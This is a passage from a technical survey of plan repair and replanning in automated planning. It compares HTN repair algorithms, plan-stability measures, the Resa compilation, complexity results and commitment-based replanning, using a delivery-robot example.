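Suppose the designer has also written methods for getting to the lift by corridor B, getting to bench 5 by the ramp, and delivering at bench 2. A repair program can then start with the smallest failed task and work upwards. It first looks for another way to get to the lift and finds corridor B, which gives plan B. If corridor B is also blocked, it looks for another way to get to bench 5 and finds the ramp, which gives plan D. It considers bench 2 only if the ramp fails too. The removal trees missed plan D, but this search finds it easily because "get to bench 5" is itself a task.

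Warfield, Hogg and colleagues present RepairSHOP in *Adaptation of Hierarchical Task Network Plans* (2007). In outline, it records which methods failed and which it never tried while planning. When a condition changes, it goes to the affected task and looks for an untried method that might work, moving up to the parent task if there isn't one. On 20 delivery problems, each with one fact removed from the initial state, it took 10.7 seconds on average, compared with 16.9 for planning from scratch. Although repair was faster, the new plans kept only 27% of the original steps on average.

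*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), by Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, compares three newer algorithms: SHOPFixer, IPyHOPPER and REWRITE. They find problems in different ways and use different definitions of a repair.

*Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) describes SHOPFixer, which is designed to change the original plan as little as possible. SHOPFixer adds causal links to the task tree, connecting each action to the later actions and methods that rely on its effects. When something unexpected happens, it follows these links to find the earliest action or method whose conditions no longer hold. If there is none, the plan can continue. If there is one, SHOPFixer returns to the point where the planner chose how to do the parent task, updates the state, and plans again from there. Anything the agent has already done stays fixed.

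The links save time because they show which choice to revisit. Suppose the planner chose corridor A and then made 20 unrelated choices. A program that uses *chronological backtracking* undoes the latest choice first and may try many combinations of the unrelated choices before it reconsiders the corridor. SHOPFixer can go straight back to the corridor choice, which researchers call *backjumping*.

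**IPyHOPPER** doesn't store causal links. After a disruption, it simulates the rest of the plan to see whether any action fails. It then removes the smallest subtree containing the failed action and tries other methods for that task, starting from the current state. If none work, it moves up to the parent task. Once it has a replacement, it simulates the rest of the plan again and makes another repair if a later action now fails. It continues until the simulated plan finishes or it has run out of options at the top of the tree. The program does no extra work until something goes wrong, but its chronological backtracking can waste a lot of time on irrelevant choices.

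**REWRITE**, devised by Daniel Höller and colleagues, turns the repair into a new planning problem whose solution must begin with exactly the actions the agent has already carried out. It also adds the disruption to the effects of the last of these actions. For example, if the robot has entered corridor A and found the far end blocked, the action "shelf to corridor A" gains the effect "corridor A blocked". An HTN planner then solves the whole problem from the original starting point.

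REWRITE is not designed to keep the unexecuted part of the old plan. It has no separate test of whether the plan needs repair, so the planner must solve a new problem after every disruption, even a harmless one. The other two algorithms are designed to confine changes to a small part of the tree, but neither guarantees the smallest possible change to the plan.

### Which repairs the three algorithms accept

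Zaidins and colleagues illustrate the main disagreement with a task *T* and two methods for doing it. One method consists of the actions *a*, *b*, *c*, and the other of *a′*, *b′*, *c′*. After the agent has carried out *a* and *b*, *c* turns out to be impossible.

SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER treat the attempt at *T* as a failure and start again with the other method. The complete sequence, including what the agent has already done, is *a*, *b*, *a′*, *b′*, *c′*. REWRITE can't produce this sequence, because no method for *T* starts with *a*, *b* and continues with *a′*. If *T* has no other methods, REWRITE reports that the plan can't be repaired.

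The stricter rule can rule out a repair that seems obvious. In an example from *A Comparative Analysis of Plan Repair in HTN Planning*, by Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues, a traveller takes a bus to the railway station and finds it closed. The traveller could take another bus to the airport and fly, but REWRITE doesn't allow this because neither the method for rail travel nor the method for air travel includes both the station and the airport.

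In other cases the strict rule prevents mistakes. Höller and colleagues describe a car in a city that charges a toll for each stretch of road. A correct plan contains *n* stretches of driving followed by *n* payments, and only the structure of the methods keeps the two numbers equal. If a repair program could abandon a method partway and start another, the car might drive three stretches and pay for two. Goldman and colleagues recommend REWRITE when the methods contain rules like this about which sequences are correct, and the more permissive algorithms when the exact sequence matters less.

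REWRITE also accepts some repairs that the others can't make. Suppose delivery by lift and delivery by ramp both begin with a drive from the shelf to the entrance hall. The robot plans to use the lift, but it breaks down when the robot reaches the hall. REWRITE can count the drive as the first step of the ramp method, so the robot can continue up the ramp. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER would have to start the ramp method from the beginning, with the drive from the shelf, which the robot has already left. If the designer hasn't provided a way back to the shelf, they find no repair.

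SHOPFixer checks the preconditions of methods, while IPyHOPPER's simulation checks only whether each action can run. Suppose the method for getting from the lift to bench 5 goes through a laboratory and requires permission to enter, but the driving action requires only that the robot be at the lift. If someone withdraws the permission while the robot is still at the shelf, SHOPFixer repairs the plan. IPyHOPPER leaves the plan unchanged, and the robot drives through the laboratory without permission.

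Zaidins and colleagues prove how the sets of acceptable repairs are related:

- Every SHOPFixer repair is also an IPyHOPPER repair, but IPyHOPPER accepts some that SHOPFixer doesn't.
- REWRITE accepts some repairs that neither of the others accepts, and rejects some that both accept.
- Any repair that both REWRITE and IPyHOPPER accept is also a SHOPFixer repair.

IPyHOPPER's larger set isn't necessarily an advantage. In the laboratory example, the extra repair is one that the designer meant to forbid.

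### How the algorithms performed

Zaidins and colleagues tested the three algorithms on three standard planning problems. In Satellites, spacecraft have to point and calibrate instruments and take images. In Rovers, vehicles collect samples and send data to a lander. In Openstacks, a factory makes products to fill a set of orders. Each test case combined an existing plan with one random disruption, such as an instrument losing its calibration. All three algorithms received the same cases and had 300 seconds for each.

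| Problem | Cases | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER | REWRITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 1,000 | All repaired | All repaired | About 60–85% repaired |
| Rovers | 1,000 | 973 repaired | 925 repaired | 902 repaired |
| Openstacks | 1,500 | All repaired | 1,455 repaired | All repaired |

Satellites was the easiest of the three. IPyHOPPER was slightly faster than SHOPFixer on average, even though it runs in Python, which is usually slower than SHOPFixer's compiled Lisp. SHOPFixer's detailed record of dependencies wasn't worth maintaining on problems this simple. REWRITE failed on many cases because of its definition of repair. In one, an instrument lost its calibration just before taking an image, and REWRITE couldn't recalibrate it because the methods never allow two calibrations without an image in between. REWRITE never ran out of time, and whenever it failed, it had proved that no repair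 met its definition.

On Rovers, IPyHOPPER was generally faster, but SHOPFixer handled harder problems better. IPyHOPPER ran out of time in 57 of its 75 failures, and 32 of the 75 came from a single problem that SHOPFixer repaired every time. Some cases may have had no solution, since a disruption could cut a rover off from part of the map or destroy a sample.

The results for another Rovers problem don't fit the proof that IPyHOPPER accepts every SHOPFixer repair. SHOPFixer repaired 36 of the 50 cases. IPyHOPPER repaired 32 and reported the other 18 as unsolvable, so at least four of those reports must be wrong by its own definition of a repair. The proof concerns an idealised algorithm that can make any available choice. To avoid endless loops, the program that Zaidins and colleagues tested also rejected routes that seemed to return to an earlier state, which might explain the missing repairs.

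Openstacks shows the benefit of backjumping. SHOPFixer was much faster than the others on the hardest cases, and all 45 of IPyHOPPER's failures were timeouts. REWRITE was the slowest, but it repaired every plan. Zaidins and colleagues had added an action that resets an order, because many disruptions would otherwise have been unrecoverable. This action let REWRITE continue legally after actions it couldn't undo.

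REWRITE may be able to run faster than it did in this comparison. Höller and colleagues had no working program to share, so Zaidins and colleagues wrote their own version, and only one of the planners they tried could solve the resulting problems. The original design also wasn't meant to be efficient. The comparison measured time and success but not how much of each old plan survived, so it doesn't show which algorithm is best for people who have arranged their work around the plan.

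### What each method needs

Every method here needs a description of the current state and the available actions. The table lists what else each method requires and when it does much the same work as replanning from scratch.

| Method | Also needs | When it amounts to replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Removal trees | The old plan, its causal links, and a planner that can score unfinished plans | The trees have merged into the whole plan |
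| LPG | The old plan and the goal | The search has removed every old action |
| PRIAR | The task tree and the recorded validations | No old step is usable, so every goal becomes a new task |
| SHOPFixer | The task tree, causal links, and the planner's saved choices | It has gone back to the top task |
| IPyHOPPER | The task tree, its methods, and a simulator | It has moved up to the top task |
| REWRITE | The original tasks and methods, and the actions already carried out | Every time, except that the beginning of the plan is fixed |

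The hierarchical algorithms also depend on methods that work in unexpected situations. Bansod, Patra and colleagues warn in *HTN Replanning from the Middle* that, without such methods, replanning partway through a task may fail or produce a bad plan. If every method for getting to the lift begins at the shelf, a robot stuck in corridor A can't use any of them, however good the repair algorithm is. The standard test problems have the same weakness, because their designers didn't write them for execution or repair. A program's success rate on them therefore depends partly on whether someone has added an action like the reset in Openstacks.

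## Measuring how much a plan has changed

LPG's repair version and SHOPFixer both try to keep much of the old plan, and judging how well they succeed requires a measure of how much the plan has changed. A common measure comes from *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006), which used it to compare repair with replanning from scratch.

### Counting the actions that differ

Their plan distance is the number of actions in the old plan but not the new one, plus the number in the new plan but not the old one. Saetti and Scala (2025), in *Optimally stable plan repair*, write it as

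*D*(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

where π is the old plan and π′ the new one. Repeats count, so if the old plan rides the lift three times and the new plan rides it once, that adds 2 to the distance. Two actions are the same only if all their details match. Handing over the box at bench 2 is therefore a different action from handing it over at bench 5.

Here are the distances from the delivery robot's five remaining actions to the three candidate plans:

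| Plan | Old actions dropped | New actions added | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 (the moves through corridor A) | 2 (the moves through corridor B) | 4 |
| D | 4 (all but the handover) | 2 (shelf to ramp, ramp to bench 5) | 6 |
| C | 5 (all of them) | 3 (shelf to ramp, ramp to bench 2, hand over at bench 2) | 8 |

The table counts the trip up the ramp as two moves, to match the two moves along each corridor. Earlier examples counted it as one, which would give plan D a distance of 5 and plan C a distance of 7. The ranking is the same either way, but the distance always depends partly on how finely the designer divides the actions.

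Every action also has the same weight, regardless of who depends on it. Swapping one corridor for another adds as much to the distance as moving the handover to a different bench, even though the technician would notice only the second change. Plan B has the smallest distance of the three but is the only one that arrives late. Other measures count broken promises, and *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) argues that neither kind of measure is a good substitute for the other.

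### Order and final states

Fox's distance ignores the order of actions. In the container example, the distance between "take, move, put" and "move, take, put" is 0, even though only the first plan works.

Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, take order into account by finding the *longest common subsequence*. This is the longest list of actions that appear in both plans in the same order, possibly with other actions in between. They count everything outside this list as missing from the new plan or extra in it, then divide by the combined length of the plans:

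plan difference = (missing actions + extra actions) / (length of old plan + length of new plan)

If the old plan is A-B and the new one is B-A, the longest common subsequence contains only one action. One action is missing and one is extra, so the difference is 2/4, or 0.5. For the robot, the differences are 0.4 for plan B, 0.75 for plan D and 1 for plan C.

This can overstate a change. If A and B are independent errands, swapping them affects nothing else in the plan, but the difference is still 0.5.

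Dividing by length makes it easier to compare long plans with short ones, but someone who adds up the scores of many small revisions could underestimate how far the plan has drifted. If an agent changes the plan A to A-B, and later changes A-B to B, each revision scores 1/3, but a direct change from A to B scores 1. This violates one of the properties of a mathematical distance, that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route, although Patrón and Birch say their measure has these properties. Fox's count satisfies the rule, with 1 for each revision and 2 for the direct change.

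Patrón and Birch also compare the states in which the two plans should end. The state difference is the share of all the facts in the description that are true at the end of one plan and false at the end of the other. They combine the two numbers into *plan proximity*, which is 1 for plans that match completely:

plan proximity = 1 − α × plan difference − (1 − α) × state difference

The weight α is between 0 and 1 and defaults to 0.5. Plan C leaves the robot at bench 2 instead of bench 5, which changes two facts. These add 0.2 to the state difference if the description has ten facts, but only 0.002 if it has a thousand. Describing the building in more detail therefore makes the same change count for less, unless the designer also adjusts α. The final state doesn't include the arrival time either, so plan B still ranks best.

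Final states are also useful when there is no old plan to compare with. In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026) measure disruption as the number of facts that differ between the start and the end of a single plan. In their example, two equally short plans deliver two packages by truck. One changes six facts and the other changes four, because it returns the truck to where it started, which could help with the next delivery. A count like this can't detect a change of route, since two very different routes can end in the same state.

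### Similar actions and unavoidable changes

Another complaint about Fox's distance is that it has no notion of similar actions. Goldman and colleagues point out that using truck 2 instead of truck 1 for a journey counts as much as taking a boat. They prefer *normalised compression distance*, which Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, introduced as a way to compare plans. The idea is to write both plans out as text and see how much space a compression program saves by compressing them together. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of plan *x*, and *xy* is one plan followed by the other, the usual formula is

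NCD(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Two plans that differ only in a truck's number share most of their text, so the compression distance between them is low. On a set of factory-scheduling problems, Goldman and colleagues found that compression distance gave much steadier results than counting actions, and they used only compression distance after that. Steadier results aren't necessarily more accurate, though. Compression distance also depends on the names the designer chose, because a compression program processes only the text of a plan, not what its actions do.

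All these measures also count changes that the agent couldn't have avoided. With corridor A blocked, any valid plan must drop at least two of the robot's actions. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), which studies people revising plans written by language models, separates the requested change from its side effects. Its stability score is the share of steps outside the part under revision that stay the same. If the part under revision is the robot's route to the lift, that leaves three actions. Plan B keeps all three, plan D keeps one and plan C keeps none.

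It's harder to tell whether two steps are the same when plans are written in prose, because a language model may reword a step without changing what it does. One solution is to count changed decisions instead of changed words, as *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) does for the flights, hotels and activities in a travel plan.

### Finding the closest valid plan

None of the repair algorithms in the previous section guarantees the smallest possible change. Resa, a method by Saetti and Scala, does guarantee this, with change measured by Fox's distance. It rewrites the planning problem so that the cost of a solution equals its distance from the old plan. Any existing planner that minimises cost can then find the closest valid plan.

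The rewritten problem has two stages:

1. The planner builds a new plan. Old actions are free, up to the number of times they appeared in the old plan. Any other action costs 1, and so does an extra repetition of an old one.
2. The planner uses a special "switch" action to end the first stage. For each old action it didn't use, it must now add a "give-up" action, which costs 1 and has no effect on the world.

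The new goal is the original goal plus the requirement that every old action be ticked off. The planner ticks off an action by either using it or giving it up. In the delivery example, the two moves through corridor B cost 2, the last three actions cost 0, and giving up the two moves through corridor A costs 2. The total is 4, so the planner returns plan B.

Saetti and Scala illustrate the method with an agent that has to fetch a key on a grid. Its plan has seven moves, but after the first one it finds a wall in the way. A fresh route from there takes six moves, only the last of which was in the old plan. That adds five moves and drops six, for a distance of 11. The most stable repair takes eight moves, two more than the fresh route. It uses four new moves to go back and around the wall, then follows the last four moves of the old plan. It drops three moves, so its distance is 7. Both distances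 count the first move as dropped, although the agent has already made it.

Resa ignores these extra moves because it replaces the actions' original costs with its own. It would choose plan B even if corridor B took an hour. Giving reused actions zero cost can also produce strange plans. Suppose corridor A is clear and somebody has carried the robot and its box to the lift door on the upper floor. If the robot skips the first three actions, as PLANEX would, the distance is 3. If it can return to the shelf in one move and then carry out all five old actions, the distance is only 1, so Resa would send it back to the shelf.

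### How well the method works

Saetti and Scala tested Resa on problems from the 2018 International Planning Competition, using the shortest plan from the competition as the old plan. They changed the starting state of each problem by carrying out one, two or five random actions. Each planner then had 30 minutes to solve the new problem from scratch or find a repair. These are the results for Delfi1, a planner that guarantees a plan with the lowest cost. The distances are averages over the problems it solved both ways.

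| Domain (problems) | Solved from scratch | Solved by repair | Distance from scratch | Distance by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricola (48) | 39 | 13 | 28.5 | 5.2 |
| Caldera (45) | 39 | 45 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Data-Net (48) | 39 | 48 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Nurikabe (42) | 36 | 18 | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Settlers (30) | 25 | 27 | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| Spider (51) | 29 | 34 | 37.5 | 10.4 |
| Termes (54) | 36 | 37 | 28.9 | 0.7 |
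| All (318) | 243 | 222 | | |

Repair had to give smaller distances than planning from scratch here, since Resa with Delfi1 always finds the plan closest to the original. The gap was often large. In Caldera, planning from scratch changed about four actions on average, even though the old actions still solved every problem included in that average.

Repair solved more problems in five of the seven domains, but so few in Agricola and Nurikabe that planning from scratch solved more overall. With the other three planners, repair solved slightly more in total (193 to 181 for A*, 250 to 247 for Lama and 186 to 173 for BFWS). Results again differed widely between domains. Lama solved 51 problems by repair and 15 from scratch in Data-Net, but 14 by repair and 37 from scratch in Agricola.

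Saetti and Scala conclude that repair does better after one or two random actions, and planning from scratch does better after five. The results for A* fit this pattern, but with Delfi1 the two methods were about level after one action (83 for repair and 82 for planning from scratch), and planning from scratch was already ahead after two (82 to 75). The tests also use only random actions as disruptions. These change the state but leave the agent's abilities intact, so the tests don't cover failures such as a broken wheel.

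The repaired plan is guaranteed to be the closest to the old one only if the planner finds a solution with the lowest possible cost. In these tests, Lama and BFWS stopped at their first solution, which might have a much higher cost. In Termes, where the old plans were very long, Lama's repaired plans had an average distance of 1,028 from the old plans, compared with 683 for its plans from scratch.

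Saetti and Scala also compared Resa with LPG-adapt, the version of LPG that Fox and colleagues developed for repair. LPG-adapt could handle only three of the domains, because the others contain actions whose effects vary with the circumstances. In those three, it solved 118 problems, compared with 98 for Resa with Delfi1. Resa's plans were much closer to the old ones in Agricola (18 compared with 110) and somewhat closer in Data-Net (1.9 compared with 4.9). In Termes, LPG-adapt solved all 54 problems and Resa solved 37, with average distances of 0.81 and 0.65 respectively. In some domains, local search can evidently get very close to the smallest possible change while solving more problems.

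Resa with Lama solved far more problems overall than LPG-adapt, but only because the total includes the four domains that LPG-adapt can't handle. In the other three domains, LPG-adapt solved 108 problems and Resa solved 92.

An organisation may have approved several plans for the same job. Another version of Resa looks for the valid plan closest to any of them. This gives the planner more chances of a close match but makes the problem harder. Delfi1 solved 222 problems with one old plan, 196 with two and 181 with five.

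The experiments don't show which method is faster on problems that both can solve, because Saetti and Scala report no running times other than the 30-minute limit. Their earlier paper, *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (2022), reports how many possibilities each planner examined. Planners usually examined fewer when repairing a plan, especially after small changes, because they try the free actions first. Delfi1 lost some of this advantage because it spent a lot of time preparing the rewritten problems before searching.

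In the earlier paper, repair also had a much bigger lead with A*, which solved 189 problems by repair and 118 from scratch. In the 2025 paper, the figures are 193 and 181. Nearly all of the difference comes from better results for planning from scratch.

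## Whether repair is faster and more stable than replanning

Resa solved more problems than planning from scratch in some domains and far fewer in others. Most of the old plan usually still works, but Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, found mathematically that repairing it is not, in general, less work than planning from scratch.

### No guaranteed saving

They used worst-case complexity analysis, which measures how quickly the effort of solving the hardest problems of a given type grows with their size. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The time that known methods need can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

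Nebel and Koehler pose repair as a similar yes-or-no question. Given a new problem, an old plan and a number *k*, is there a solution that keeps at least *k* steps of the old plan? In general, this can't be easier than planning, because the two questions are the same when the old plan is empty and *k* is 0. It isn't harder in general either, since both are PSPACE-complete.

People expect repair to save time because the new problem is nearly the same as the old one. Starting from an empty plan doesn't test this well, so Nebel and Koehler also consider the smallest possible change, in which the goal gains a single fact. If a program could always make this kind of repair quickly, anyone could use it to plan quickly from scratch. They would start with an empty plan and no goals, add the first goal and repair the plan, add the second and repair it again, and so on. A problem with 30 goals would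 take 30 quick repairs. But planning is hard, so some of those repairs must be hard too.

This argument doesn't depend on how much of the old plan the program keeps, so it applies to every repair method. Nebel and Koehler say that it also covers a change to a single fact in the starting state, the kind of change an agent faces when it finds a corridor blocked.

### Why keeping more of the plan can be harder

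Their other main result is that *conservative* repair, which keeps as many of the old steps as possible, is NP-complete for some types of problem where a computer can quickly find a plan from scratch. NP-complete means that no known method is fast in every case.

The proof is easier to follow as a story about doors. A caretaker plans to lock the left and right doors in each of 20 corridors and then switch on an inspection system. The caretaker cannot unlock a door once it is locked. Then the goal changes so that every corridor needs at least one open door. Each inspector also has a demand, for example that the left door in corridor 3, the right door in corridor 8 or the left door in corridor 11 be open. The inspections can start only once the system is on.

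Requiring the caretaker to keep as many of the old steps as possible turns an easy problem into a hard one. Planning from scratch is easy because the caretaker can leave every door unlocked and switch on the system. To keep the most old steps, the caretaker should lock one door in each corridor, if some choice of doors meets all the demands. There are about a million ways to choose the doors, and each further corridor doubles the number. Finding a choice that works is the *satisfiability problem*, which is NP-complete.

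Their results also imply that a program can't, in general, quickly find the largest reusable part of a plan and then fill in the rest, because finding that part is at least as hard as planning. Nebel and Koehler point out that PRIAR uses a fast procedure to decide what to keep, so it can't always keep as much as possible, although Kambhampati and Hendler had described their problem as one of minimal modification.

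The proof with the doors applies when the kept steps stay in their original order. Nebel and Koehler also considered a count that ignores order, as Fox's plan distance does, and couldn't find a case where it made an easy planning problem hard. But Fox's distance also counts added actions, which causes a different difficulty. If the old plan is empty, the closest new plan is the shortest one, and finding the shortest plan can be much harder than finding any plan. Stacking blocks is a standard example. This helps explain why Resa, which looks for the closest plan, sometimes does worse than a planner that starts from scratch.

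Nebel and Koehler conclude that keeping as much of the plan as possible makes sense only if there is a separate penalty for dropping a planned step. An agent that only needs a working plan quickly should treat the old one as a source of suggestions.

### What happens outside the worst case

A repair program could be much faster than a planner on almost all problems and still have the same worst case. Nebel and Koehler accept this and cite an analysis by Tom Bylander in which modifying a plan for a similar problem takes less work on average, but they doubt its assumption about how many actions are available. Gerevini and Serina also accept the worst-case result but say that adapting a plan can be much faster in practice when it needs only a few changes.

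"A few changes" can mean several things, and not all of them make repair easy. De Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, study a simple kind of reuse that keeps the old plan in one piece and adds steps before and after it. They ask which limits on the added steps guarantee that the computation stays manageable as the rest of the problem grows. They write facts as variables with values, such as "robot's location = shelf".

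| What is limited | Does this guarantee manageable work? |
|---|---|
| The number of added steps | No |
| The number of different actions the added steps can use | Yes |
| The number of variables those actions mention | No |
| The number of values those actions mention | No |
| Both the variables and the values | Yes |

The first row is surprising. A program that can add only five steps still has 10¹⁵ possible sequences if it has 1,000 actions to choose from. With only four actions, the program can reach only a small number of different states, however often it repeats those actions, so it can check every state.

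These guarantees also depend on the old plan passing through the same states. When de Haan and colleagues let the program reuse the list of actions without those states, none of the limits they studied was enough to provide them. This is less encouraging for an agent in the middle of a plan, since a disruption usually means that the old states no longer apply.

Nebel and Koehler also tested two programs that adapt stored plans to new problems. One of them, SPA, had to build a stack of eight blocks. When all the blocks started on the table in both the old and new problems, adapting a plan never took longer than making one from scratch. When some of the blocks started in stacks, adapting a plan sometimes took more than five times as long. Nebel and Koehler had turned off SPA's special rules for stacking blocks, and they say it performs much better with them.

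The other program, MRL, was always slower at adapting block-stacking plans than at making new ones, but it saved time on tasks involving email. The difference came from *matching*, which means working out which object in the new problem corresponds to which object in the old one. Eight identical blocks can be matched in many ways, but email tasks have fewer possible matches because a message can't be matched with a mailbox. An agent repairing its own plan can usually skip this stage because the objects are the same.

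The time saved by repair also depends on how fast the planner is when it plans from scratch. PRIAR saved a lot of time on large block-stacking problems partly because its own planner slowed down so much as problems grew. Nebel and Koehler add that PRIAR's test problems were unusually easy, because a planner could always build the final stack from the bottom up without putting any block aside.

### Experiments with disrupted plans

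Fox and colleagues (2006) compared repairing a plan, using their version of LPG, with replanning from scratch after a change to the problem's starting state or goals. Repair kept more of the old plan and could also produce the new one more efficiently.

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) compares repair with replanning in several domains, including DriverLog-Time, in which drivers deliver packages by truck and each action takes a certain amount of time. In that domain, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan, and replanning changed 66.0%. Somebody following the plan would expect to see these actions first. This result covers only one step in one domain, so it doesn't mean that replanning typically changes two-thirds of a plan.

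Tewari also reports that repair's advantage grew with the size of the problem. A simple explanation is that the work of repairing a plan depends mainly on how much has broken, while the work of replanning depends on the whole problem. If two actions fail, a planner starting from scratch has to find 20 actions for a 20-action plan and 200 for a 200-action plan, while the repair might be about the same size in both cases. But when a plan's actions depend heavily on one another, two failures can spoil most of what follows, and the repair grows too.

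The 2006 experiments were limited to changes that came before the agent had started to act. Goldman and colleagues wanted to test disruptions that arrive partway through a plan, so in 2020 they wrote an addition to LPG that works out the state at the moment of the disruption and passes on only the remaining actions. They then tested LPG and their own SHOPFixer, which works with the SHOP3 planner.

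The experiments used 70 problems from three domains, with 10 random disruptions for each. Every disruption either made a later action impossible or stopped the plan from reaching its goal. The experiments compared each program with the same planner starting from scratch.

| Domain | Problems | Examples of disruptions | Speed with SHOP3 | Speed with LPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openstacks | 30 | A shipment fails | Repair faster | Repair faster |
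| Rovers | 20 | A sample disappears, or something blocks a line of sight | Repair faster | No clear difference |
| Satellite | 20 | An instrument loses its calibration or power | Repair faster | No clear difference |

LPG's results on Rovers are probably weak evidence about repair, because the problems were too easy for LPG. Both methods averaged 0.02 seconds on each of the first 17 problems. On the last and slowest problem, repair took 0.05 seconds and replanning took 0.04. Goldman and colleagues also suspect that LPG's lack of a general advantage comes from the choice of domains. Still, the lack of advantage fits Nebel and Koehler's earlier finding that repair can save little time when planning from scratch is already very fast.

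SHOPFixer's speed depends on causal links that SHOP3 has to record while making the original plan, even for plans that never fail. If recording them took long enough, repair would only move the work to an earlier stage. Goldman and colleagues measured planning time with and without the records and judged the extra time acceptable.

Repair also gave more stable plans with both planners, as measured by compression distance. SHOPFixer achieved this even though repairing a task discards the existing steps for later tasks under the same parent. In the delivery example, finding a new way to the lift would also discard the steps for riding it and driving to bench 5. The planner may well choose the same steps again, but it doesn't have to.

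The disruptions in these tests were somewhat artificial. Goldman and colleagues designed them to keep the problems solvable, so the tests include no cases where the agent should give up. They also left out goal changes, partly because they had no good way to measure the size of such changes.

Together, the two studies are good evidence that repair programs keep more of the old actions. They don't show that repair protects people who were relying on the plan, because neither Fox's distance nor compression distance includes what other people expect. Testing this would require recording what people were relying on before the disruption and checking whether they still got it.

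### The case for replanning from scratch

The best-known success for replanning came from a competition in which actions had random outcomes. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes the program, which converts the problem into one without probabilities, either by assuming that each action has its most likely outcome or by treating each possible outcome as a separate action that the agent can choose. The program gives this simpler problem to FF, a fast classical planner, and follows the resulting plan until something unexpected happens. It then discards the plan and calls FF again from the new state, rather than preparing for the possible outcomes in advance.

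FF-Replan, which ignores probabilities when planning, won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004, ahead of programs that reasoned about them. It also performed best on the 2006 competition's problems, though it wasn't an official entry. These results show that an agent with a fast planner can perform well without keeping any of its old plan, but not that replanning beats repair, because the main comparison was with programs that tried to prepare for surprises in advance.

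Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic Planning vs. Replanning*, argued that the competition problems had made this strategy look better than it is. In many of them, an unlucky outcome only delayed the agent, which could always try again. In one of their counterexamples, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen down. The person can call for help, wait for somebody to put the ladder back, and climb down safely, or climb down without the ladder, which is quicker but carries a 40% risk of a fatal fall. A planner that ignores the risk prefers the second plan because it has fewer steps, and replanning can't help after a fatal fall.

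Repair would fail here too, because both methods change the plan only after a surprise, and neither helps if the first surprise is fatal. The person on the roof needs a better original plan. Little and Thiébaux's objection is a good reason to think ahead when mistakes are irreversible, but it doesn't favour repair over replanning.

A more direct argument for replanning is that a repaired plan can be worse than a new one. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt's repaired plans were slightly longer, and Resa would send the delivery robot through corridor B even if the ramp were much faster. Tewari's model of the choice includes a *quality gap*, the difference in value between the repaired plan and the best plan available after the disruption. The gap grows with the share of the plan that the disruption affects.

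Tewari assumes that replanning always finds the best available plan, and says that this deliberately biases the model against repair. Real planners often don't find the best plan. FF is fast partly because it doesn't have to find the shortest one. Deep Space One's planner spent four hours on the original plan. If an agent with such a plan has only a few seconds to respond to a failure, repair may produce a better plan than replanning because it keeps some of the results of those four hours.

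## Keeping promises rather than keeping actions

An old plan can matter even when reusing it saves no time. In 2005, William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati argued that it matters because of the commitments it has created. Once an agent announces a plan, others start to rely on it. A new plan should take account of what they rely on, which may have little to do with how many of the old actions it reuses.

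*A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, which Cushing later co-wrote with Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, gives a fuller account of the argument. It describes a traveller flying from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stopover in Las Vegas, where a friend has arranged to meet them at the airport. When a cheaper fare becomes available, the traveller has to consider the friend, the money already spent on a non-refundable ticket, and a deadline for reaching Los Angeles before switching. The paper describes all three as commitments, although the ticket is only a cost to the traveller unless somebody else is relying on it.

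The traveller has promised to be at a meeting, not to take a particular flight. Driving to Las Vegas in time would keep the promise without using any of the original flights. Talamadupula and colleagues accept that staying close to the old plan can sometimes keep promises too, but they expect most real surprises to make much of that plan unusable. They give no figures to support this expectation.

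### Three versions of the problem

Talamadupula and colleagues describe replanning as a problem that many different algorithms could solve. An agent that was in state *I* with goal *G* is now in state *I*′ with goal *G*′, which may be the same as *G*. It needs a plan that leads from *I*′ to *G*′ and satisfies a set of constraints, ψ, that come from the old plan. The problem has three versions, which differ in what ψ contains. Their examples are about rovers on another planet.

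| Version | What ψ contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan afresh | Nothing | A rock blocks the route, and the rover needs a new path immediately |
| Stay similar | The old plan's actions | Mission controllers and onboard checks have to approve every change |
| Honour commitments | What others are relying on | Another rover is counting on this one to send its data to Earth |

This separates how a planner makes the new plan from what the plan is meant to preserve. A planner can keep every promise even when it starts from scratch, provided the promises are in ψ. If they aren't, a repair program can break all of them even though it starts from the old plan.

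### Turning a promise into a goal

The simplest way to make a planner keep a promise is to add it to the goal. For the delivery robot, that means requiring a handover at bench 5 by 10:00. Plan B goes through corridor B and arrives at 10:10, and plan C goes to bench 2, so only plan D meets this goal. But if the ramp were closed too, plan D would be impossible and the planner would report no solution, even though plan B could still deliver the box ten minutes late.

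Talamadupula and colleagues therefore treat commitments as *soft goals*, which a plan can leave unachieved at a price. Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, show how to turn a problem with soft goals into an ordinary one. The planner first makes a plan as usual and then uses an "end" action, after which it can't add any more ordinary actions. For each soft goal it must then add one of two bookkeeping actions:

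- "Collect" costs nothing but requires the soft goal to be true.
- "Forgo" requires the soft goal to be false and costs the penalty.

This is similar to the way Resa makes a planner pay for each old action it gives up. If *c*(π) is the cost of the ordinary actions in plan π, and *u*(*p*) is the penalty for missing soft goal *p*, the full cost is

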